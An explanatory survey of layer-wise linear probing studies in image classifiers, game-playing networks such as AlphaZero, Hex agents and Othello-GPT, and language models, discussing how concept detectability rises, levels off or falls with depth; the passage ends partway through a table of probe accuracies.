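The ResNet-50 errors fall at an uneven pace. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, report a much more regular pattern in a different quantity, which compares the spread of activations within each class to the distance between classes. Let $x_{ki}$ be a layer's activations for example $i$ of class $k$, $\bar{x}_k$ the mean of that class, and $\bar{x}$ the mean of all $n$ examples. With $n_k$ examples in class $k$ and $K$ classes, the spread between and within classes is

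$$SS_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})^\top, \qquad SS_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}(x_{ki}-\bar{x}_k)(x_{ki}-\bar{x}_k)^\top$$

and the "separation fuzziness" is

$$D = \text{Tr}(SS_w\, SS_b^{+})$$

The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because $SS_b$ usually has none. A small $D$ means that each class forms a tight cluster compared with the gaps between the class means. He and Su's law states that each layer multiplies $D$ by roughly the same factor $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1:

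$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0$$

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. He and Su trained nine fully connected ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using three depths and three training algorithms. In all nine, the correlation between layer number and $\log D$ was between −0.997 and −1.000. The 4-layer networks are a weak test, because almost any steadily falling curve looks straight through only four points. The correlations for the 20-layer networks, which are a much better test, were −0.997, −0.998 and −0.999. In one of these networks $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every 3.45 layers and ended at about 2% of its value for the raw pictures.

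He and Su found the same pattern in convolutional networks and, when they measured once per block, in residual networks. It holds for the training data and only late in training. Before training, $D$ may even grow with depth. At first the early layers improve faster than the late ones, which later catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear after about 100 passes through the data and kept getting clearer until the 600th.

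$D$ can fall without the concept becoming easier to detect linearly. Suppose that the concept $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that a layer has two activations, $z_1 = c + u$ and $z_2 = u$, where $u$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and $D = 4$, which suggests that the classes overlap heavily. But a linear probe can compute $z_1 - z_2 = c$ and make no errors. If the next layer outputs $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_2$, $D$ drops from 4 to 0, although the best probe was already perfect. The affine part of a layer can therefore lower $D$, but it cannot improve the best linear probe. Separately, Zhang, Chen and colleagues caution that measures built from class means are sensitive to outliers.

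More depth also does not always give better separation. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher $D$ than the 8-layer ones. He and Su found that the best depth was 6 layers for handwritten digits, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### The tunnel effect

In many classifiers, the label's profile levels off before the output, though it might be expected to keep rising if every layer made equal progress. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides a trained classifier into an "extractor", whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a "tunnel", whose layers add almost nothing to probe accuracy. The paper places the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% on a stricter criterion.

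| Network | Layers | Dataset | 95% reached at layer | 98% reached at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and the other two datasets have ten. In VGG-19, a convolutional network without residual connections, more than half the layers belong to the tunnel. In ResNet-34 the tunnel is shorter and its start can be harder to place. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the start nine layers deeper.

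The tunnel effect is compatible with He and Su's law, because $D$ can keep falling once the classes hardly overlap, while accuracy has little room left to rise. Take two equally common classes on a line, with means at $+1$ and $-1$ and normally distributed activations around each mean. If $D$ is 1, 1/4 and 1/16 in three successive layers, the error of the best probe is 16%, 2.3% and 0.003%. $D$ falls by the same factor each time, but accuracy rises and then levels off. Masarczyk and colleagues similarly found that, across the tunnel in VGG-19, the clusters kept shrinking and their centres kept moving apart while probe accuracy barely changed.

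The length of the tunnel depends on how large the network is for its task. When Masarczyk and colleagues made fully connected networks deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and only the tunnel grew. When they trained ResNet-34 on only 30% of the CINIC-10 classes, with the same number of training steps, the tunnel began at layer 9 instead of 17. More training images had no such effect. VGG-19 reached the threshold at the same layer on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which has several times as many images.

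This helps explain why Alain and Bengio saw no plateau in ResNet-50, whose last block still cut the error from 0.39 to 0.31. ResNet-50 is a residual network with 1,000 classes to separate, and both features are associated with short tunnels. *The Tunnel Effect* leaves open whether the residual connections shorten the tunnel.

### Coarse classes before fine ones

In the same network, probe accuracy can level off for one concept while it keeps rising for another. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) used 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes to fit two sets of probes to ResNet-152, one to identify the class and the other to distinguish animals from objects. Accuracy on animals and objects levelled off around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network, after layer 151. In a Vision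 Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a transformer processes words, accuracy levelled off around block 11 of 24 for animals and objects and around block 18 for the 300 classes.

A coarse distinction is easier in one respect, because a probe that mistakes a wolf for a husky picks the wrong one of the 300 classes but is still right that the picture shows an animal. But merging classes can also make a linear probe's job harder, so this advantage alone does not guarantee an early plateau. Suppose that four classes sit at the corners of a square. A softmax probe can identify each class, but no linear probe can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the XOR problem. Doimo's result therefore implies that ResNet-152 places its activations for animals largely on one side of a flat boundary well before it has separated the individual classes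 as far as it eventually does.

Doimo also looked for clusters without using labels, by finding regions where many images have similar activations. In ResNet-152, the probe accuracies rose almost steadily with depth, but the clusters appeared abruptly. Clusters matching the animal/object division emerged only around the layer where the coarse probe reached its maximum, and those matching the 300 classes emerged only near the output. A probe trained on labels can draw a boundary through an evenly filled region, but a clustering method needs a gap. Whether a network seems to refine its representation gradually or in a few late steps therefore depends partly on the measure. In the Vision Transformer, the first matching clusters instead appeared some blocks before the probes levelled off.

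### Snakes and spatial frequencies

Animals and snakes are groups of ImageNet labels, so training rewards a network for distinguishing them from other images. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, compared "snakes", which combines 17 ImageNet classes, with "high-low frequency", a visual pattern that is not a label. The pattern is a transition from a finely detailed area to a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and averaged the probe results over five of them.

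Probe accuracy for snakes rose with depth throughout the network. For the high-low frequency pattern, it was highest in the middle layers and lower in the earliest and latest ones. Konz and colleagues suggest that the later layers combine the pattern into higher-level concepts related to the labels. If so, the pattern becomes harder to detect once the network has used it, though we cannot tell from the probes whether the late layers discarded it or re-encoded it nonlinearly.

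The contrast between the two curves is suggestive, but it is based on little data. The validation set for high-low frequency had only 20 images, compared with 170 for snakes, so each high-low frequency image counted for five percentage points. The choice of examples also favours a peak in the middle. Konz and colleagues chose as positive examples the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another classifier, InceptionV1. A concept defined by what mid-level neurons respond to is likely to be easiest to detect at a similar stage of a similar network. Konz and colleagues also point out that a probe might do well simply by detecting boundaries.

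The probes for snakes seem to rely on different evidence at different depths, although the concept label is the same throughout the profile. Konz and colleagues estimated which training images most influenced each probe's predictions. At an early layer these were images with textures common on snakes, and in deeper layers they were pictures of whole snakes.

### What the deeper layers lose

On the stronger reading of distillation, deeper layers also discard information that the task does not need. Tunnels provide some of the clearest evidence for this in image classifiers. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not been trained to distinguish. In most cases, probe accuracy for these classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell, while accuracy for the trained label stayed level through the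 tunnel.

The decline came with a fall in the number of directions in which the activations varied appreciably. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, the number of directions whose singular value in the covariance matrix was at least a thousandth of the largest. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank dropped to roughly the number of classes. Ten clusters fit in very few dimensions, which leaves little room for differences within a cluster that might separate other categories.

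They also trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Afterwards they fitted a new linear classifier for the first five classes. Its accuracy was 74.4% on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when the activations had also passed through a tunnel.

In both experiments, properties outside the current task became less linearly detectable, but the information may still have been present. The numerical rank leaves out directions with little variance, and such a direction can still carry a concept perfectly. A nonlinear decoder might also recover some of what Masarczyk and colleagues' linear probes missed. Doimo found that the clusters present in the raw images disappeared in the first part of ResNet-152, and that by layer 34 the activations formed a single group. Doimo interprets this as the network removing structure that is irrelevant to classification, but images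 that no longer form clusters can still differ in ways that a decoder could use.

*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) studies information loss without choosing a concept, by measuring how well a decoder can reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output. For example, a typical layer in the middle of ResNet-50 maps a patch of 3 × 3 positions in 128 channels, or 1,152 numbers, to 128 numbers. The decoder must reconstruct the 1,152 numbers from the 128. Recoverability is the $r^2$ of this reconstruction on held-out images, and the main results use a linear decoder.

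Spiridonov and colleagues tested nine classifiers trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell with depth across the layers whose filters cover more than one position, from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer. In layers whose filters cover a single position and that increase the number of channels, recoverability was close to 1 at every depth.

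Depth is not the best predictor of recoverability, although this pattern looks at first like progressive discarding. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many directions account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches and divided this number by the number of output channels. They call this ratio effective compression. Layers with a higher ratio tended to have lower recoverability in every network with enough layers to analyse. In one group of ResNet-50, four layers with patches and outputs of the same size had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their compression ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. The layer with the highest recoverability was the one whose input varied in the fewest directions.

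They also replaced the weights of each layer with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches. Averaged over layers, recovery with the trained weights differed from recovery with random weights by −0.103 to +0.039, and by only −0.003 in ResNet-50. Trained filters therefore lose not much more on average than random ones, so most of the loss at a given layer comes from squeezing a varied input into a limited number of channels. Training can still affect the loss indirectly by shaping the inputs to later layers.

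A comparison of two tasks illustrates this indirect effect. At the last layer of VGG-16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. The average gap between the tasks was almost the same with random weights at the probed layer, so it came from the layer's inputs. A likely explanation is the low rank that Masarczyk and colleagues found in the tunnels of networks with ten classes. If earlier layers have reduced the activations to a few directions, a late layer can preserve nearly all of what remains, so high recoverability deep in a network can be a sign of earlier compression.

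It is equally hard to draw conclusions about the whole network from low recoverability. Neighbouring patches overlap, so numbers the decoder cannot reconstruct from one output position may be recoverable from the positions around it. The ResNet-50 layer in the example has 128 channels in and 128 out, so its full output contains as many numbers as its full input unless it also skips positions. Residual connections can also carry the input past the layer. Spiridonov and colleagues describe their values as lower bounds, because more powerful decoders kept improving the reconstruction in layers with a real bottleneck. Their measure also gives most weight to whatever varies most in the input, whether or not the task needs it, so a fall in recoverability does not by itself show that a network selectively discards irrelevant information.

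### Position, size and pose

Under strong distillation, a system that recognises objects discards everything except the category, so an object's position or size should become harder to decode with depth. *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (Hong, Yamins and colleagues, 2016) tested this in the brain. The ventral stream is a series of visual areas that supports object recognition, and inferior temporal cortex lies near its end. The study examined properties independent of an object's category, including position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio.

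Hong and colleagues found that object properties other than category became more linearly decodable along the ventral stream, and that decoding accuracy in inferior temporal cortex matched human performance. They found the same pattern across the stages of a hierarchical neural network model. They conclude that the visual system extracts category and the other properties together.

The result for position is unsurprising if position is treated as a high-level property. The pixels of a cluttered photograph determine where a car is, but a weighted sum of them cannot easily locate it, because the car's colour, shape and background vary from picture to picture. A system has to distinguish the car from everything else before it can locate it, and much of that processing also helps to recognise it as a car. A network can therefore make a property easier to extract even if its training labels do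 not include that property.

The finding is a counterexample to the idea that deeper layers always carry less information about everything except the category. It does not contradict the tunnel results, which concern artificial networks with more layers than a small task requires. A brain can also use an object's position, for example to reach for it, so preserving position in the ventral stream is useful in a way that does not apply to a ten-class classifier. Position might become easier to decode in a classifier's extractor and harder in its tunnel, but neither Hong and colleagues nor Masarczyk and colleagues tested this.

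### Flat stretches with and without a function

A trained classifier's profile can reveal problems that its loss does not. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a network that was too deep to train normally, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, to recognise handwritten digits. They then added a connection that bypassed the first half, which allowed the network to learn. Its loss looked normal, but probes after 2,000 training steps showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, although the weights there were not zero.

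A tunnel also has a flat profile, but at high accuracy instead of low, and its weights change much less during training than the extractor's. Its layers still mattered in a trained VGG-19. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values from before training, performance deteriorated significantly.

Probes show only where a particular kind of predictor can read a property, and comparing many networks shows only how common a given profile shape is, so neither could have settled this question. In another intervention, Masarczyk and colleagues used the VGG-19 that had learned two sets of five classes in turn, and swapped the tunnels from the two stages. The extractor from the first stage reached 92.0% accuracy on the first five classes with its original tunnel and 92.5% with the later one. The tunnel's contribution was therefore not specific to the classes it had last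 learned.

They also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch. These performed about as well as the original, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor. A network could therefore learn the same task without the tunnel layers, even though the full network needed them after being trained with them.

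## Game-playing networks: profiles of concepts that were never labelled

In the image classifiers, detectability rose most steadily for training labels or groups of them, which the networks were trained to separate. Game-playing networks are a harder test because they can learn to play without receiving labels for concepts such as "check" or "threat".

### Why games are a useful test

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. It is trained to match the results of games it plays against itself and the move probabilities from a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to explore possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier evidence of human concepts in networks came mostly from systems trained on human data, where the labels may have imposed human categories. Because none of AlphaZero's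 training targets come from human players, human labels cannot explain any human concepts found in its network.

Chess also has many concepts that a program can compute exactly from the board. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and isolated pawns. Human annotation errors therefore cannot lower the scores.

The concepts are still related to the task. To choose good moves, a network has to work out which pieces attack which squares, even though nobody labels the attacks.

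### AlphaZero across depth and training

McGrath and colleagues fitted a sparse linear probe for each concept to each of AlphaZero's 20 residual blocks, and repeated this at many checkpoints during AlphaZero's million training steps. Each numerical concept had 100,000 training positions. Some yes-or-no concepts had fewer after their training sets were balanced, with the smallest set containing 50,363. All positions came from human games, so the test material stayed the same while AlphaZero's own style of play changed.

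McGrath and colleagues used two controls. The first fits the probe to the raw input, to show what the network's computation adds. The second replaces the concept with random numbers from a normal distribution, and is meant to check that the probes pick up specific concepts and do not merely separate arbitrary points. However, random numbers have no connection with the board, so no probe can predict them for new positions, whatever the network has computed. This control can reveal overfitting or leakage between training and test data, but it cannot show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network's computation or from the probe itself.

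The probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Accuracy was very low early in training, began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, accuracy started to improve at around 32,000 steps, about when AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves. A second training run produced similar plots.

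The probes detected some concepts poorly in every layer. The number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop had a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Many of the failures involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause, since a probe needs more weights to track pawns, the most numerous pieces.

An $r^2$ below 1 can partly reflect a difference between AlphaZero's and Stockfish's assessments of a position, as well as information that the probe failed to find. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of squared errors for Stockfish's total score at block 10. In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave such captures out because its search follows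 exchanges further before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search has no such extension, so its network has to allow for unfinished exchanges.

Accuracy rose over the first blocks for check, queen capture and threats. It rose throughout the network for mate threats, which are positions where the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, so not all such calculation happens in the tree search.

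One rise in score with depth almost certainly reflects the probe's limits rather than new information in later layers. McGrath and colleagues also defined a material count, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Their sparse probes could predict each side's total at every depth, including the input. The difference between the two totals became predictable only after training, and the score improved with depth. Yet this difference is an exact weighted sum of the input's piece positions, so an unrestricted linear probe would score 1 at layer 0. A sparse probe can't give a weight to every piece on every square. McGrath and colleagues infer that later blocks encode the difference more compactly, which makes it easier for a sparse probe to predict.

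The bishop pair may be a similar case. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites it as a concept that AlphaZero represents most clearly in middle to late layers, very late in training. But a player's two bishops nearly always stand on squares of opposite colours, so counting bishops is almost enough to detect the pair, and a linear probe with enough weights can count them on the raw board.

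### How far information travels in one block

Part of the rise for threats follows from the network's architecture. A 3 × 3 convolution computes the new activations at each square from that square and its immediate neighbours. After $k$ convolutions, an activation can depend on squares up to $k$ steps away, an area called its receptive field.

A bishop on a1 can capture a queen on h8, seven squares away, if the diagonal between them is clear. The activations at h8 cannot depend on the bishop until the seventh convolution. With two convolutions per block, the seventh is in the third or fourth block, depending on how many convolutions come before or within the first block.

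The limit still applies when a probe reads all 64 squares at once, because the probe can only add up contributions from different squares. The capture depends on the combination of a bishop at one end, a queen at the other and nothing in between, so some activation has to respond to that combination before the probe can detect it. An activation at d4, rather than h8, could in principle do this after only four convolutions, because d4 is three steps from a1 and four from h8.

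McGrath and colleagues argue that the score rises steadily with depth because probes on the earliest blocks can detect only captures by nearby pieces, and longer captures become detectable later. They found supporting evidence without concept labels by approximating the activations at each square as a sum of 36 recurring patterns. In the first block, one pattern marked possible diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares. In the third block, another pattern showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

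Receptive fields can explain a rise only in the first few blocks. No two squares on a chessboard are more than seven steps apart, so by the fourth block every activation can depend on the entire board. The profile for mate threats keeps rising long after that. In checkmate, the king is under attack and has no safe square, and the defender cannot block or capture the attacker. Checking each of these conditions depends on first calculating which squares are under attack, and this sequence of dependent steps is a more plausible reason for the later rise.

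Transformers can help separate the effect of distance from other causes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Attention can connect any two tokens in a single layer, so if long-range captures became gradually easier to detect across the network's 15 layers, the rise would need an explanation other than distance.

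*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses a different method to track Stockfish 8 concepts through a 15-layer chess transformer. It extracts move probabilities from every layer and uses Stockfish to evaluate the position after each legal move. The resulting curves show which concepts a layer's high-probability moves would favour, so they are closer to a measure of behaviour than to a layer profile. Threats could be perfectly detectable in a layer that gives no extra probability to moves that create them.

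### Why some profiles fall

In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the scores for the Stockfish concepts of threats, material and imbalance peaked at an early block and then dropped sharply. Imbalance compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. For instance, a pair of bishops scores higher than a bishop and a knight.

McGrath and colleagues think these concepts are probably intermediate results that help later blocks but do not feed directly into the choice of move or the predicted result. This interpretation applies whether the later blocks discard the information after using it or re-encode it nonlinearly.

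Even if the network discards some information about these concepts, it is unlikely to discard all of it, because the last block still needs to indicate where the pieces are for the network to assign probability to legal moves. McGrath and colleagues traced individual activations through all 20 blocks by measuring how they varied with piece placement in 1.4 million positions. They found that some features persist while others are replaced. One activation at the square e4 responded to opposing central pawns from the first block to the last. Another at e4 responded at first to an enemy bishop and eventually to a knight attacking the square.

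Threats, material and imbalance are all functions of the board, so if block 20 still encodes the pieces' positions, it also retains the Shannon information about these three concepts. The network can still lose a computed result, for example when a later block overwrites an imbalance score but preserves the positions used to compute it.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to fit a nonlinear probe to block 20 and compare its score with that of the same kind of probe on the raw input. The comparison is needed because a powerful probe might recalculate the concept from the piece positions. If the probe does no better on block 20, the network has probably discarded the result and kept only the information needed to recalculate it. If it does much better, and almost as well as on the block where the linear profile peaked, the network has probably recoded the result. McGrath and colleagues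 used only sparse linear probes, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

A third possible explanation is that the concept remains linearly encoded but is spread over more activations than a probe with a strong sparsity penalty can use. If so, an ordinary linear probe with a milder penalty would not show the drop. McGrath and colleagues mention spread-out encodings as a possible reason for their probes' modest scores on threats in general, because the probes did well on specific threats such as a capturable queen.

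The network may also combine a concept with others. Suppose an early block encodes material $m$ and king safety $k$ separately, and a late block retains only the sum $m + k$, which is enough to evaluate the position. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the $r^2$ of the best linear probe for material falls from 1 to 0.5. The evaluation stays the same, although the late block no longer separates a material advantage from a safer king.

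For material, McGrath and colleagues' analysis of the network's output supports this explanation better than it supports simple disuse. They predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of each position from six Stockfish concepts. Material was the first concept to matter during training, from 16,000 steps, whereas imbalance contributed almost nothing. The network may make little use of Stockfish's version of imbalance after the early blocks, but its evaluation clearly depends on something close to material. McGrath and colleagues also take the drop as evidence that AlphaZero assesses material imbalance differently from Stockfish, as earlier analysts of its games had suggested. If so, a probe for Stockfish's assessment fits late blocks less well because they contain AlphaZero's own assessment.

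### Middle and final layers in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study of AlphaZero agents that play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. The study's main network has eight layers of 512 units and plays on a 9 × 9 board.

Lovering and colleagues chose nine patterns from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. Each pattern came in two versions. In the long-term version, the pattern is somewhere on the board among random enemy pieces, and using it does not immediately win the game. In the short-term version, additional pieces link the pattern to the player's edges,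 so using it is enough to win. The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept. The negative examples had the same pieces, but the ones that formed the pattern were moved at random.

The probes usually detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the final ones. The order was the same in networks with two and four layers. As a kind of control task, Lovering and colleagues checked that the probes did better on real boards than on boards with consistently scrambled cells.

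Lovering and colleagues offer two untested conjectures about why short-term concepts peak late. These concepts may need information from more of the board and therefore more layers. They may also influence the next move directly, which would place them near the output. The way the boards were built suggests a simpler version of the second idea. In a short-term example, the player is about to win, and moving the pattern's pieces at random will usually break the connection. A probe could tell the original boards from the altered ones by reading how likely the player is to win, which the last layer has to encode anyway. If so, the late peak shows where the network encodes the predicted result more than where it encodes the bridge.

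Lovering and colleagues see the same order in the AlphaZero chess plots, where "in check" is clearest in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones. They call this grouping informal, and the original chess study did not group its concepts by time horizon.

In the Hex network, concepts were easiest to detect in middle or final layers, even though its receptive fields were not limited. The first layer multiplies the whole flattened board by a matrix of weights, so every unit can depend on every cell from the start, and the network has to learn which cells are neighbours. A concept can therefore peak late without limits on how far information can travel.

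Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use the patterns, by setting up positions in which the player had to respond correctly to win. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns that help to form connections. The other two patterns mark cells that neither player should fill. In about 25% of tests on these, the agent played moves that could not affect the outcome, and the probes detected these patterns less well than the others. AlphaZero's training does not reward quick wins, so a wasted move does not reduce the agent's reward if the game is already won. These results agree with the weaker reading of distillation, in which a network makes information easier to extract if the task requires it.

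The agent's play improved before the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the tree search found the concepts first and that the network then learned them by imitating the search. The whole system can therefore play well even when the probe score for the network alone is low.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict a legal next move in the game Othello. Its input is only the sequence of squares played so far, so it never receives the board itself. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a straight line. The main version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not play against itself and is not trained to win.

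The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and tested the network on games outside that data, the error rate was still only 0.02%. Legal moves depend on the colour of every disc, which in turn depends on all the earlier flips, so they looked for a representation of the board in the activations.

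Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate of only 1.7% at layer 7. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes predicted the board almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello-GPT in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found the same contrast. Their linear results appear below with Li and colleagues' nonlinear ones.

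| Accuracy after layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

Nanda and colleagues report almost identical accuracies for the new labels, although their table seems to place them one layer too early. Its first column lists 90.9% accuracy for a token's vector before any layer has acted on it. That vector contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which is too little information to identify that much of the board.

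A disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership (mine or yours) and the player to move. The disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Even if a layer encodes ownership and the player to move perfectly, each along its own direction, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. A nonlinear probe can combine them, which is why the board seemed to be encoded nonlinearly.

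The flat linear profile for black and white is also close to what this explanation predicts. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76.5% of the time (53% plus half of the remaining 47%). Their best linear score, 79.6%, is only slightly higher, so the black/white profile mainly measures how well the probe finds empty squares.

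AlphaZero's designers avoided this problem by always presenting the board from the viewpoint of the side to move. McGrath and colleagues defined their concepts from the same viewpoint, for example "I can capture the opponent's queen". Probes for "White can capture Black's queen" might have faced the same XOR problem.

The three states of a square also become detectable at different depths. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% immediately after it. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so attention only has to collect the earlier moves. This jump includes a gain in Shannon information at the token, unlike a rise between AlphaZero's blocks. Ownership takes more layers to compute because it depends on which pieces have been flipped.

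Nanda and colleagues found another concept they had not expected, namely which discs the latest move flipped. The score for this concept rose from 75 to 97 out of 100, then fell slightly over the last two layers. The flips are the difference between the previous board and the current one. A program would typically update the board move by move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot repeat such an update for up to 60 moves, so it remains unclear how the network uses the flips.

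Hazineh and colleagues trained versions of the network with one to eight layers and found that accuracy at a given layer was similar whatever the total depth. The first layer of a one-layer network, for example, did about as well as the first layer of an eight-layer network. Shorter networks therefore do not compress the profile into fewer layers. This resembles the fixed-length extractors in image classifiers, except that here the shorter networks end before the profile has levelled off.

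Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT often predicts the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. This is the reverse of a common account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which probes got the whole board right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The effect remained when only 90% of the board had to be correct. Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them.

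Nanda and colleagues warn that the labels "black" and "white" seem natural to a human observer but may not suit the network. They compare this to finding a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance appears directly in Newton's law of gravity.

A researcher who is free to redefine concepts risks defining one as whatever a late layer happens to make linear. Two findings besides the probe scores support the mine/yours definition. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend only to every second move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changed the predicted moves largely as the altered board would require, so the network's output depends on those directions.

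## Language models: profiles that rise, level off or fall

Most large language models, like Othello-GPT, learn to predict the next token in a sequence. The concepts researchers look for in text are less clearly defined than the positions of discs on a board, and a single word is often enough to predict the label. A profile can therefore rise in the early layers even if the concept is hard.

### The Concept Depth study

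Jin, Yu and colleagues propose in *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024, published at COLING 2025) that language models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They fitted a logistic probe to every layer of nine models: Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters), LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion) and five sizes of Qwen (0.5 to 14 billion).

The nine datasets all have yes-or-no labels. Cities, CommonClaim and Counterfact contain true and false statements. STSA and IMDb contain film reviews, Sarcasm contains news headlines, and HateEval contains tweets that may be hate speech. StrategyQA contains questions that take several unstated steps to answer. Each Coinflip example lists who flips a coin and who doesn't, followed by the question of whether the coin is still heads up.

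Jin and colleagues sort the resulting profiles into three groups. For Cities, STSA, IMDb and Sarcasm, accuracy rises suddenly and settles in the intermediate layers. For CommonClaim and HateEval, accuracy is stable from the shallow layers on. Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip take more layers to classify, and accuracy on the last two tends to peak in the middle of the network. Jin and colleagues call the first two groups easy and the third complex. The table shows probe accuracy in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, next to the average accuracy of three chat models that answered the same questions directly.

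| Dataset | Group | Chat models | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Sudden rise | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| STSA | Sudden rise | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | Sudden rise | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
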